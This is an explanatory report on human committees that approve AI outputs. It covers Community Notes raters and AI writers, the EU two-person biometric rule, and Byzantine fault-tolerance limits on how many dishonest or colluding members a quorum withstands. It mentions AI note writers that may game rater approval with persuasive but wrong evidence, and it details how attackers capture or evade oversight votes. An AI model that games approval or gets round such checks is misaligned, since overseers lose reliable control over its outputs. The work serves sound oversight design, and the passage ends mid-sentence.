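# Dishonest members in human committees that oversee AI: how many a quorum can tolerate

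## What an oversight committee decides and who counts as dishonest

Some outputs of AI systems take effect only after several people have approved them. For example, a text stays a draft, or a facial-recognition match stays a suggestion, until enough reviewers vote yes. This is called multi-party authorisation, and it is used because one reviewer may make a mistake or act corruptly, and a second may catch it. If enough reviewers vote for private purposes, their approval carries no information about the output. How many is enough depends on the number of votes an output needs, the size and make-up of the group, and how often its honest members make mistakes.

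Researchers have measured little of this in groups of people who judge AI. Most of the theory comes from distributed computing (where the "members" are machines that may fail or send false messages), voting theory and research on crowdsourced work. However, in one very large public system, people alone decide what happens to AI outputs, and the system publishes its data.

### Community Notes on X

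Community Notes, which began as a pilot in January 2021, lets volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to posts on X. Other volunteers rate the notes, and X shows a note to everyone only if the ratings favour it. Since September 2025, AI systems have also been able to write notes, but not to rate them. Li, De and colleagues (2025) defend this division of labour in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, arguing that people's trust in a note depends on who evaluated it rather than who drafted it.

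In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe how a post gets a published note. They work on Community Notes, so their figures are the operator's own. Users ask for a note on a post or otherwise signal doubt about it, and the system sorts these posts into feeds by the strength of the demand. An AI writer picks up a post, searches the web and X, and either declines or drafts a note. The biggest AI writer, the Community Writer, belongs to the Community Notes team. It passes its drafts through filters, some of which predict whether raters will find a note helpful. On the largest feed in June 2026, it drafted notes on 76,787 posts and submitted notes on 8,981 of them. Raters therefore see drafts that software has already selected for their chance of approval.

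Contributors then rate each note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and an open-source algorithm turns the ratings into one of three statuses. X shows notes that are "Currently Rated Helpful", while "Currently Rated Not Helpful" amounts to a refusal. All other notes stay in "Needs More Ratings". The algorithm favours notes that win support from raters who usually disagree, rather than simply counting a majority. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* explains that a note with dozens of mostly positive ratings can remain in "Needs More Ratings" if those ratings come from one political side. The Community Writer checks incoming ratings every 60 seconds and deletes notes that look likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings, so some bad drafts disappear before the raters have formally refused them.

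AI writers' share of all notes written in a month rose from 0.2% in September 2025 to 12.7% in March 2026, according to R Street Institute's analysis of the public data. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reports that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. By June, the Community Writer alone accounted for 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed, according to Miller and colleagues. They also report that the daily number of shown notes, from people and AI together, rose by 86% between the start of September 2025 and 20 September 2026.

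Published studies differ on whether raters approve AI notes more often than human ones, largely because they measured different sets of notes. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its notes with human notes on the same posts. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covered the whole platform, including "collaborative" notes, which an AI drafts and revises in response to human suggestions. X showed only 1.8% of the collaborative notes.

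| Source | Period | AI notes shown | Human notes shown | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute | Sept 2025 – March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% | All notes |
| Li and Bakker | Nov 2025 – Jan 2026 | 13.07% | 18.02% | One AI writer, and human notes on the same posts |
| De and colleagues | Feb – 5 May 2026 | 14.1% | 9.0% | Notes since collaborative notes began |
| Miller and colleagues | June 2026 | 7.9–10.5% | 10.4% | AI: Community Writer, per post, by main feed. Human: only notes with a verdict or at least 10 ratings |

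The field test by Li and Bakker is the exception because its AI notes often came late. X opened a post to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it, and on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Late notes collect fewer ratings, which lowers their scores. When Li and Bakker rescored the notes using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher for helpfulness (0.21 against 0.18), though the difference in the share that would have qualified for display was not statistically significant.

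The raters vote on whether a note is helpful, and they can find a false note helpful, so none of these percentages measures how often they were right. The nearest thing to a check on accuracy is a result that Miller and colleagues cite. In 2024, before AI writers arrived, Allen and colleagues judged 97% of the notes they examined on COVID-19 and vaccines to be entirely accurate.

### A committee of two in European law

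The EU's AI Act provides for a much smaller committee. Article 14(5) concerns remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people without their active involvement, for instance by matching a CCTV image against a database. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the organisation using the system may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

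The two-person requirement has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The rule does not apply yet, so there are no field results to report. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed it. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* dates that regulation to July 2026, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including biometrics.

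The wording also sets the number of confirmations without limiting how many people can be asked. Under a literal reading, an organisation that asked five reviewers and got two confirmations would comply, even if the other three had said no. A court might well read the wording more strictly.

Multi-party authorisation for AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, is mostly at the proposal stage. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes that when an AI assistant requests a payment, releasing it should take two of three possible signatures. The assistant must sign, and so must either its human user or an underwriter who covers the risk. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report that more than 20 leaders and experts ranked permission frameworks for AI agents, a broader category, third in importance among things the field still has to develop.

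### The terms

A committee has *n* members, possibly drawn from a larger pool, whose votes decide whether an AI output takes effect. An output needs *q* approving votes, where *q* is the approval threshold, called the quorum in distributed computing. The European rule sets *q* = 2. Community Notes fixes neither *n* nor *q* in advance, since a note's committee is whoever rates it. De and colleagues found a median of 12 raters for an AI-written note and 23 for a human-written one.

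Of the *n* members, *f* are dishonest, meaning they vote for a hidden aim rather than for what they judge correct. The dishonest share, α, can refer to the committee, where it equals *f*/*n*, or to the pool from which members are drawn, and the two may differ a lot. A pool in which one person in ten is dishonest will occasionally produce a committee of five with three dishonest members.

Honest members make mistakes too. Honest accuracy, *p*, is the chance that an honest member votes correctly on a given output. Safety depends on *p* for bad outputs, which can be much lower than a reviewer's overall accuracy. If nine outputs in ten are good, a reviewer who approves everything is right 90% of the time but never stops a bad output.

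A committee can make two kinds of error. In a false approval, it lets a bad output through. In a false block, it refuses a good output or leaves it undecided. False blocks are hard to count on Community Notes. The builder of one AI writer says in Agents of Influence's *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that raters may not publish a correction even if it is accurate and neutrally worded. NewsGuard, which rates the credibility of news sites, found no note on 93.1% of the false claims about the 2026 US midterms in its sample, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*. That figure is not a rate of false blocks, because some of those claims may have had no note simply because nobody wrote one.

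In everyday speech, "quorum" means the number of members who must take part for a vote to count. This attendance quorum is different from the approval threshold, *q*. If a committee of nine has an attendance quorum of five and decides by a majority of those present, three votes can approve an output when only five members attend. With *q* = 5, the same committee always needs five votes. A member's absence has the same effect as a no vote under a fixed threshold, but under an attendance quorum it can either invalidate the vote or lower the number of approvals required. Community Notes has something close to an attendance quorum, since a note generally needs about ten ratings before X will show it and about five before it can count as refused. Miller and colleagues report that 54% of the notes in "Needs More Ratings" had fewer than ten ratings in June 2026.

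### Five people approve the same bad note

Suppose a post claims that a video of ballots in a rubbish skip is from this week. An AI writer drafts a note that says the video is from 2020 and links to a news report. The note is wrong, because the report is about a different video. Five raters mark the note helpful.

The first rater opens the link, compares the pictures and believes the note. She is mistaken but honest. Li and colleagues worry that an AI writer optimised for approval may become good at persuading raters like her with solid-looking evidence, whether or not its notes are true. They do not measure this risk, but the Community Writer learns from what raters found helpful in the past, so the incentive exists.

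The second rater has rated forty notes this evening and now presses "helpful" without reading them. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this habit "consent fatigue" in people who face many permission requests from AI agents, though it again gives an argument without data. The careless rater counts as honest because he has no hidden aim, but his *p* on bad outputs is still close to zero.

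The third loathes the party that the post supports and enjoys seeing it contradicted. She is an honest member with a skewed *p* if she believes the note because it suits her, but dishonest if she would approve it knowing it to be false. She is hard to classify because her vote is the same either way. Analysing real ratings, De and colleagues found that people who rate collaborative notes are more politically polarised than other raters and far more active, averaging 936 ratings each against 252. These findings don't show how many of them vote against their own judgement.

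The fourth thinks the note is wrong but approves it because someone is paying him. The fifth is a fake identity, one of several accounts that a single person secretly controls (the literature calls this a Sybil attack). The fake identity adds a vote but no additional judgement, so *f* counts memberships rather than people.

So this committee of five has either two or three dishonest members, depending on what the third rater was thinking. With *q* = 3, three dishonest members could have approved the note on their own, while two would have needed an honest member to make a mistake.

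### Collusion, and when an attacker can act

Dishonest members collude when they vote by a common plan, but five members can cast identical votes without one. If the person who pays the fourth rater also runs the fifth account, those two collude. The partisan may have cast the same vote without having heard of either.

On a single output, a colluder's vote counts the same as that of a partisan who acts alone. Over many outputs the difference matters a good deal, because colluders can vote honestly for months and then vote together on the one output they care about, or stay away together when absence helps. Partisans who act alone cannot coordinate like that, and the votes of those on opposite sides partly cancel out. A limit that holds against *f* colluding members therefore also holds against *f* dishonest members who have no plan, and most of the theory assumes collusion.

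The number of members an attacker must corrupt also depends on when he can act. If a lottery picks five reviewers from a pool of 1,000 for each output, and *q* = 3, an attacker who must act before the draw has to corrupt a large part of the pool to have a decent chance of controlling three seats. An attacker who can act after the draw, while the members are still deciding, needs to corrupt only three people, and he may be able to find out their names. Researchers in distributed computing call the first attacker static and the second adaptive.

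Real committees are often not chosen by lottery. If an organisation assigns the same two trained employees to confirm every biometric match, an attacker knows whom to target long before a given match comes up. On Community Notes, people see a note before deciding whether to rate it, so a dishonest rater can choose the notes where his vote is useful. The committee also changes between drafts. De and colleagues found that when a collaborative note had at least two versions, only 40.9% of the first version's raters came back for the second.

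### What "tolerate" can mean

A claim that a committee tolerates *f* dishonest members may be about capture or about error rates. Capture means that the dishonest members can fix the decision whatever the honest members do. Whether they can depends only on *n*, *q* and *f*, not on how good the honest reviewers are. A claim about error rates means that false approvals (or false blocks) stay below a stated limit with *f* dishonest members present. Evaluating that claim requires a value for *p* and an assumption about whether honest members err independently.

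The European pair shows how much the two can differ. Let *n* = 2 and *q* = 2, and suppose that an honest reviewer wrongly confirms 5% of false matches. Two honest reviewers who err independently will both confirm a false match 0.25% of the time. If a dishonest reviewer who confirms everything replaces one of them, he still cannot approve a false match alone, so he has not captured the power to approve. But the rate of false approvals rises twentyfold, to 5%. The committee therefore tolerates one such member if the organisation accepts a rate of up to 10%, but none if its limit is 1%. The dishonest reviewer could also block every match by refusing to confirm it, and his honest colleague could not override him.

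## How many dishonest votes can approve or block an output

We assume for now that honest members approve every good output and refuse every bad one, so we can work out how many dishonest members a committee can withstand just by counting votes. Real reviewers make mistakes, which lowers the limits given below.

If an output is bad, all the honest members vote no. Only the *f* dishonest members can vote yes, so the output passes if there are at least *q* of them. They cannot capture approval as long as

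*f* ≤ *q* − 1.

If an output is good, the *n* − *f* honest members vote yes, and the dishonest members vote no or stay away. The output still passes if the honest votes reach *q* on their own, which means *n* − *f* ≥ *q*. The dishonest members cannot capture blocking as long as

*f* ≤ *n* − *q*.

Both limits are theorems, if very small ones. They always add up to *n* − 1, so each extra vote that an output needs lets the committee withstand one more dishonest member on approval and one fewer on blocking. For a committee of nine:

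| Votes needed (*q*) | Dishonest members withstood on approval | Dishonest members withstood on blocking | Withstood on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

In a committee of nine, a simple majority threshold ensures that four dishonest members can neither approve an output on their own nor block one that all the honest members support. No other threshold withstands four dishonest members in both cases. Unanimity withstands eight on approval, but it lets a single dishonest member block everything. Adding a tenth member does not raise the joint limit above four. With *n* = 10, the committee withstands four dishonest members on approval and five on blocking if *q* = 5, and the reverse if *q* = 6.

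Adding reviewers without raising *q* does not increase the number of dishonest votes needed to approve an output. If the EU's two-person rule allows two confirmations out of five, two dishonest reviewers could approve a false match, just as they could in a committee of two. The larger committee is harder to block, since it can still confirm a true match when three members dishonestly refuse, whereas one refusal is enough to block a committee of two. But an attacker seeking two dishonest votes for approval has five people to choose from instead of two.

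### When only some members turn up

These limits assume a fixed threshold. Many human bodies have an attendance quorum instead and decide by a majority of those present, which can cut the number of dishonest votes needed almost in half.

If a committee of 21 always needs 11 votes to approve an output, it takes 11 dishonest members, or 52% of the committee, to approve one without any honest votes. If the rule is instead that 11 members must be present and a majority of those present decides, six dishonest members can approve whatever they like at a meeting with only five honest ones, although the six make up only 29% of the committee. This share falls towards a quarter in larger committees, because the dishonest members need just over half of a quorum that is itself just over half of the committee. In a committee of 101, for example, 26 are enough.

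The six dishonest members have this power only at a poorly attended meeting. If at least seven of the 15 honest members come, they have the majority. The number of dishonest members the committee can tolerate therefore depends on how many honest members attend each meeting.

Dishonest members can also block an output by staying away. Suppose ten honest members attend and vote to approve a good output. If the six dishonest members attend and vote no, the output passes by ten votes to six. If they stay at home, the ten members present are too few for a quorum, and the vote doesn't count.

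Computer scientists face a similar problem in networks whose participants come and go. *Minority Corruption Resilience in Byzantine Generals With Unknown and Fluctuating Participation* (Malkhi, Momose and Ren, 2022) gives a protocol for one step of reaching agreement in such a network, with a sketch of a proof. The protocol tolerates *f* dishonest participants if at least 2*f* + 1 participants are active in every round, even if nobody knows how many there are. Participants must also have verifiable identities, and honest messages must arrive by the next round. For the committee of 21, the same condition would require at least 13 members at any meeting that six dishonest members might attend.

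### Where the limit of one third comes from

Work on fault tolerance often uses a stricter limit, under which fewer than a third of a group's members can be dishonest. A committee of nine could then tolerate two dishonest members rather than four. This limit comes from distributed computing, where members may have no shared record of who voted for what.

In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980), Pease, Shostak and Lamport showed that a group of three computers cannot always cope with a single faulty one. People had generally assumed that the two working computers could outvote it. Lamport decided that the problem needed a story to get more attention, so *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals, some of them traitors, who surround an enemy city and can communicate only by messenger.

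In the basic version, a commander sends an order to his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. Every message arrives unaltered, and the receiver knows who sent it and notices if one is missing. But a traitor can say whatever he likes, including different things to different people.

Three generals cannot solve this problem if one is a traitor. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 says the commander told him to retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 can't tell which. He must obey a loyal commander, so he has to attack in both cases. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat if the commander tells him to. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

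A fourth general makes the problem solvable. The three lieutenants tell one another what order they heard from the commander, and each follows the majority. If one lieutenant lies, each of the other two still has two true copies of the order and only one false one. If the commander is the traitor, the lieutenants are all loyal, so they end up with the same three orders and make the same choice.

Tolerating *f* traitors requires at least 3*f* + 1 generals. For larger groups, the proof has each of three generals play the parts of up to *f* others, so any method that worked for 3*f* generals would also work for three, which is impossible. Lamport and colleagues show that the limit is still one third when the generals need only rough agreement, such as attacking within ten minutes of one another.

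### Two quorums and a silent member

The same limit appears when members approve proposals by vote. Suppose an AI system drafts two night rotas for a hospital, X and Y. Either would do, but only one can take effect. A rota needs two approvals from a committee of three. The dishonest chair approves both rotas, then sends X to one honest colleague and Y to the other. Each colleague approves the rota they receive, so both rotas have two approvals, although neither honest member has made a mistake.

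To rule this out, any two groups large enough to approve a rota must share at least one honest member, who will not approve both. Two groups of *q* members in a committee of *n* have at least 2*q* − *n* members in common. Up to *f* of those may be dishonest, so the committee needs

2*q* − *n* > *f*.

It must also be able to decide when the dishonest members say nothing, so the honest members have to be numerous enough to approve a rota by themselves:

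*q* ≤ *n* − *f*.

Putting the largest allowed threshold, *q* = *n* − *f*, into the first inequality gives *n* − 2*f* > *f*, or *n* > 3*f*.

A committee of three cannot meet both requirements with one dishonest member. If approval takes two votes (*q* = 2), a dishonest chair can get both rotas approved, and if it takes three (*q* = 3), he can block everything by not voting. A committee of four can meet both requirements with *q* = 3.

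A committee of nine can tolerate at most two dishonest members, with *q* at 6 or 7. A simple majority, which does far better in the table above, tolerates none under these conditions, because two groups of five may have only one member in common.

Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, designed a system for networks that may delay or lose messages, where a dishonest machine that refuses to answer looks the same as an honest one that is slow. The system must therefore be able to proceed after *n* − *f* replies. But the *f* missing replies may all be from honest machines, and then *f* of the replies that did arrive could be dishonest. The other *n* − 2*f* replies must outnumber them, which again gives *n* > 3*f*.

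### What a public record changes

A committee can avoid most of this by entering each vote once in a record that all members can see. A member then cannot tell one colleague that he voted yes and another that he voted no. If a missing vote also counts as a no after a deadline, nobody has to guess whether a silent member is dishonest or just slow.

Lamport and colleagues suggested that the generals make their final decision by majority vote. The difficulty was ensuring that every loyal general counted the same list of votes, and a public record provides that list.

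Jaffe, Moscibroda and Sen (2012), in *On the Price of Equivocation in Byzantine Agreement*, attribute the one-third limit to equivocation, which means saying different things to different members. If all members hear every message, *n* > 2*f* is enough. Adding the two counting limits, *f* ≤ *q* − 1 and *f* ≤ *n* − *q*, gives the same condition, 2*f* ≤ *n* − 1.

A limit of one half applies only if the committee must stop dishonest members both from approving bad outputs and from blocking good ones. If it only needs to stop bad outputs from being approved, it can raise *q* and tolerate many more dishonest members, as the unanimous committee of nine does.

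The record has to identify what the members voted on as well as how they voted. In the rota example, a list that named the rota would have exposed the chair, but one that said only "approved" would not. Lamport and colleagues describe a similar problem in hardware, where processors connected to the same wire can still read different inputs. A faulty device can send a weak signal that some processors read as 0 and others as 1, and even a working device can cause a mismatch if its value changes while the processors are reading it. Reviewers who open the same link at different times may likewise see different texts if the AI has revised its draft in between.

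A shared record also requires some trust in whoever keeps it. If the record keeper can change votes or show different copies to different people, a dishonest keeper may be able to control the decision alone, however large the committee is.

### Reaching one half with signatures

A committee whose members exchange votes by private message can still tolerate any dishonest minority if the members sign their votes. In the three generals story, the two lieutenants could show each other the commander's signed orders. Two conflicting orders with his signature would expose him as the traitor, and both lieutenants could then apply the same fallback rule, such as retreating. With signatures, loyal lieutenants can agree on a commander's order no matter how many traitors there are. But if the group then decides by majority vote, the honest members must still outnumber the dishonest ones. Lamport's note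 on the 1980 paper by Pease and colleagues accordingly gives 2*f* + 1 processors as enough to tolerate *f* faulty ones when messages are signed.

The signature method relies on deadlines, because a lieutenant has to know when to stop waiting for messages. Clement, Junqueira and colleagues proved in *On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation* (2012) that without deadlines, signatures alone leave the limit at one third. A dishonest member can send contradictory signed messages to two honest colleagues, who may act before comparing them.

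Preventing members from contradicting themselves isn't enough on its own either, because a dishonest go-between can misreport what a colleague said if nobody can pass on proof of it. With both safeguards, 2*f* + 1 members are enough even without deadlines. The computer systems that inspired this work prevent contradictions with a small piece of trusted hardware in each machine. In a human committee, a numbered ballot that each member can sign only once might do the same.

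### Giving several parties the power to prevent harm

So far, every member has had one equal vote. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) considers decisions made in several steps, each controlled by one party. It counts a party as responsible for a harmful outcome if, at some point, that party could have prevented any harm, whatever the others did. A process has *k*-oversight if every harmful outcome it can produce has at least *k* responsible parties.

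Guarding against *k* colluders requires (*k* + 1)-oversight, so that at least one responsible party is not colluding. That party can prevent the harm by itself if it acts correctly.

One of their examples has six factories and three lakes. The factories take turns dumping a load of waste, and each can choose between two lakes. Four loads in one lake kill its fish. If one AI agent controls all six factories, it alone is responsible when fish die. In another arrangement, one agent controls the first three factories and a second agent controls the last three. Either agent can save all the fish by putting one load in each lake, because the other agent's factories can add at most two loads to any lake. This arrangement has two-oversight, so one rogue agent cannot kill any fish as long as the other spreads its loads this way.

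Mohsen and Naumov prove that if any division of control achieves *k*-oversight, some division among just *k* parties does too. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds such a division or shows that none exists. Both results are theorems and were not tested on people or AI systems.

If a committee votes in turn and "harm" means approving a bad output, this kind of oversight amounts to a veto. When all nine members must approve, each could have stopped a bad output by refusing. The committee therefore has nine-oversight and withstands eight colluders, as in the last row of the table. Any one member can also block a good output, which is the weakness shown in that row.

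A majority vote does not pass the test. Suppose a committee of three needs two approvals, and the first two members to vote approve a bad output. Neither could have been certain of stopping it, because if either had refused, the other two could still have approved it. No one is therefore responsible in Mohsen and Naumov's sense. Yet one dishonest member cannot get a bad output approved if the other two never err, because he would be one vote short. Peer oversight requires a single party that can stop the harm alone, so it is a sufficient protection but not a necessary one, since honest members can also stop the harm by voting together.

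The theorems cover only decisions that the parties make one after another. Mohsen and Naumov give an example of a simultaneous vote, in which three agents decide by paper ballot whether to spare a cat. All three vote to kill it. None of them could have saved the cat alone, so by the same definition nobody is responsible, although most people would blame all three.

### A Byzantine committee of AI systems

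deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose applying the limit of one third to AI systems themselves. Several AI modules would receive the same input, and an output would take effect only after enough of them agreed on it. To withstand *f* faulty modules, the design uses 3*f* + 1 modules and requires 2*f* + 1 votes, so one fault calls for four modules and three votes. The members of this committee are machines. Human review appears mainly as an alternative for cases where there is time for it, though the paper suggests that a person might one day join the vote. It is a design proposal and reports no experiments.

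Whether the design needs a fourth module depends on how the votes are collected. The paper allows a dedicated component to collect every module's output. If that component is trustworthy, a module cannot send different outputs to different recipients, and three modules with a two-vote threshold can withstand one fault. The fourth module is useful if the modules must agree by exchanging messages.

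For five modules with one fault, deVadoss and Artzt suggest acting once "at least 3 (or 4)" have signed off. Three is too few if modules can contradict themselves, because two groups of three may have only the faulty module in common. The inequality 2*q* − *n* > *f* requires four. But two votes are enough if there is one shared record and the only aim is to keep a single compromised module from issuing a command.

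A harder problem is that AI systems may disagree even when all of them are working properly. Castro and Liskov require every machine to start in the same state and to compute the same result from the same request, so honest machines always agree. deVadoss and Artzt instead recommend modules with different designs, training data and suppliers, so that they do not all fail in the same way. Such modules can give different answers, and their paper suggests translating these into a common set of options before the vote. That's practical for a car that must either brake or continue, but less so for a written report, because two good reports will rarely have the same wording.

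The paper's car example also shows why it matters which action needs the votes. Four of five modules identify an object on the road as a plastic bag, while the fifth identifies it as a person. The car follows the majority and drives on, even if the fifth module is right. A rule that required all five to agree before the car continued would have stopped it, but would also let any faulty module stop the car for no reason. The paper recognises this trade-off and suggests unanimity for extremely sensitive actions.

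The proposal also depends on no more than *f* modules failing at once. Castro and Liskov assume that machines fail independently, and say that keeping failures independent under malicious attack takes steps such as giving each machine different software, passwords and administrators. AI modules with similar training may have the same flaw, and deVadoss and Artzt accept that a flaw affecting more than *f* of them would void the guarantee. They point to the Space Shuttle, which had four computers running the same software and a backup running independently written software. They also concede that modules with the same flawed objective could agree on a bad decision every time.

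Protection may end abruptly once there are too many faults. Li and Mazières point out in *Beyond One-third Faulty Replicas in Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems* that traditional protocols guarantee nothing once failures exceed the number they are designed to tolerate, and that malicious machines can then make users accept arbitrary results. A system of seven modules that can withstand two faults may therefore offer no protection against three.

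## How honest mistakes lower the limit

Honest members sometimes approve a bad output by mistake, so dishonest members can pass it with fewer than *q* votes of their own. How far this lowers the limit depends mainly on how accurate honest members are, *p*. Analyses usually start from a theorem about groups in which everyone is honest.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet considered a group that chooses between two verdicts by majority vote. One verdict is correct, and each member votes for it with the same probability *p*, which is above one half but below 1. The members err independently, so one member's mistake does not make another's more likely.

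Under these conditions, a larger group with an odd number of members is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as members are added. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (Mossel, 2020) notes that the approach to certainty follows directly from the law of large numbers, which mathematicians already knew, so Condorcet's new contribution was the comparison between group sizes. With *p* = 0.8, one member is right 80% of the time, three members 89.6% and nine members 98.0%. With *p* = 0.6, nine members are right only 73.3% of the time, and it takes about 100 to reach 98%.

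*Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Shteingart, Marom and colleagues, 2020) gives a short proof of the first part. Suppose two members join a committee. They can change its decision only if the two sides were one vote apart. In that case, they correct a wrong decision if both are right and overturn a correct one if both are wrong. If each member is right with probability *p*, corrections are *p*/(1 − *p*) times as common as wrongly overturned decisions, or four times as common when *p* = 0.8, so adding the two members helps on balance.

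By the same argument, a larger committee does worse if *p* is below one half. A majority of nine members with *p* = 0.4 is right only 26.7% of the time. *Accord* (2026), a design for settling disputes on the Solana blockchain, gives the same warning and adds that "no mechanism whatsoever creates competence". For safety, the relevant *p* is accuracy on bad outputs, so recruiting more reviewers who approve nearly everything makes a false approval more likely.

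The calculations below assume, as Condorcet did, that honest members err independently. Members who share a source of error do worse than calculated here.

### Adding members who always vote wrongly

Condorcet's result can hold even when members differ in accuracy. *More, better or different?* (Arrhenius and Markström, 2024) reviews a version in which each member has their own probability of being right. A very large committee is still almost certain to reach the correct verdict if the average of these probabilities stays above one half by some fixed amount.

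A dishonest member who always votes for the wrong verdict is simply a member with an accuracy of zero. If a share α of the committee is dishonest and the rest have accuracy *p*, the average is (1 − α)*p*. A large committee that decides by majority is therefore reliable if

(1 − α)*p* > 1/2,

which is the same as

α < 1 − 1/(2*p*).

| Honest accuracy (*p*) | Dishonest share a large committee can withstand |
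|---|---|
| 1.0 | below 50% |
| 0.9 | below 44% |
| 0.8 | below 37.5% |
| 0.7 | below 29% |
| 0.6 | below 17% |
| 0.5 | none |

If each honest member votes correctly with probability *p* = 0.8, a committee of 1,000 reaches the limit at 375 dishonest members. Of the 625 honest members, about 500 vote correctly and 125 make a mistake. The 125 mistakes and the 375 dishonest votes also add up to 500, so the vote is tied.

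The vote is tied whether the output is good or bad, so neither changing the threshold nor interpreting the totals in some other way would help. This is an instance of a general statistical result that *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) describes. If an adversary can choose a share ε of the data, nobody can reliably distinguish two distributions that differ by no more than ε/(1 − ε) in total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that they assign to any event. An honest member approves a good output with probability *p* and a bad one with probability 1 − *p*, a gap of 2*p* − 1. Setting ε/(1 − ε) equal to this gap gives ε = 1 − 1/(2*p*), the limit that majority voting already reaches. A committee can exceed this limit only by using information beyond the votes on one output, such as each member's past record.

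Assuming that dishonest members always vote wrongly may seem too pessimistic, since they would need to know the correct verdict. *Asymptotic Analysis of Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (2014) considers weaker attackers in a sensor network, where each compromised sensor has only its own unreliable reading and can do no worse than report the opposite. The paper proves that at least half of the sensors must be compromised before the reports become useless, however inaccurate the readings are. The same limit of one half would apply to committee members who vote against their own judgement, because their mistakes would sometimes make them vote correctly.

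But a dishonest reviewer usually wants a particular output approved. He can vote yes without knowing anything about it, and if the output is bad, his vote is certain to be wrong. The lower limit, 1 − 1/(2*p*), therefore applies to a reviewer paid to approve a specific output.

### A committee of nine

The formula describes very large committees, but most review committees are small. With nine members and *q* = 5, a bad output passes if at least 5 − *f* of the 9 − *f* honest members approve it by mistake. The table shows how often this happens if honest members err independently.

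| Dishonest members (*f*) | Honest mistakes needed | False approvals, *p* = 0.9 | False approvals, *p* = 0.8 | False approvals, *p* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 of 9 | 0.1% | 2.0% | 26.7% |
| 1 | 4 of 8 | 0.5% | 5.6% | 40.6% |
| 2 | 3 of 7 | 2.6% | 14.8% | 58.0% |
| 3 | 2 of 6 | 11.4% | 34.5% | 76.7% |
| 4 | 1 of 5 | 41.0% | 67.2% | 92.2% |

The counting limit for this committee is four dishonest members. But with four, one mistake among the other five is enough to approve a bad output. At *p* = 0.8, the chance that all five judge an output correctly is 0.8⁵, or 32.8%, so the committee approves 67.2% of bad outputs. A single reviewer with the same accuracy would approve only 20%.

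Each dishonest member removes a vote that would probably have been correct and reduces the number of honest mistakes needed for a false approval. If honest members vote correctly with probability *p* = 0.8, the committee can tolerate one dishonest member when the organisation accepts a false approval rate of 10%, and none when its limit is 5%. If *p* rises to 0.9, the committee can tolerate two at either limit. The rates of false blocks are the same as those of false approvals if honest members are equally accurate on good outputs and dishonest members vote to block those outputs.

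Three dishonest members out of nine (33%) is below the large-committee limit of 37.5%, yet more than a third of bad outputs still pass. With the same dishonest share, a committee of 99 passes about 15% of bad outputs, and a committee of 999 passes about 0.1%. Above the limit, larger committees pass more bad outputs. Four dishonest members out of nine let through 67.2%, while 44 out of 99 let through 97.5%.

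### Why there is no single safe percentage

*Aggregate Disambiguation Systems* (Lago, Castellana and Nemše, 2026) describes this dependence on accuracy and committee size more generally. It studies how often a panel voting on whether to accept a proposed answer reaches the same decision as the whole population of evaluators from which it is drawn. Its key quantity is "clarity", written γ, which is the distance between the share of the population that would accept the answer and the threshold for acceptance. If 80% of evaluators would accept an answer and the threshold is one half, γ is 0.3.

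In their first model of an attack, each seat on the panel has a probability α of going to a dishonest evaluator. Once γ among the honest evaluators falls to

γ = α/(2(1 − α)),

the attacker has an even chance of reversing the decision. If most honest evaluators favour the correct verdict, then *p* = 1/2 + γ, and this is the same limit as before in different notation. But their model says nothing about which verdict is correct. A population that agrees on a wrong answer also has high clarity.

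In this model, the number of dishonest evaluators on a panel varies by chance, so small panels do worse than the table for nine members suggests. With exactly two dishonest members, the false approval rate is 14.8% at *p* = 0.8. If each of the nine seats instead has a two-in-nine chance of going to a dishonest member, the rate is about 22%, because some panels end up with three or more.

The second model has a stronger attacker, who corrupts only evaluators who would otherwise have supported the honest decision. This attacker needs to corrupt only a share α = γ of the population, or *p* − 1/2. In a population of 1,000 with *p* = 0.8, 800 would vote correctly, and converting 300 of them produces a tie. An attacker who corrupts people at random needs 375, because 75 of those would have voted wrongly anyway. The relative difference grows as accuracy falls. At *p* = 0.6, the targeted attack needs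 only 10% of the population rather than 17%. However, the targeted attacker must know in advance how people would vote on the output in question.

The limits drop further if the organisation wants the attacker to succeed no more than 1% of the time. For *p* = 0.8, the formulas in Lago and colleagues' paper give these approximate shares:

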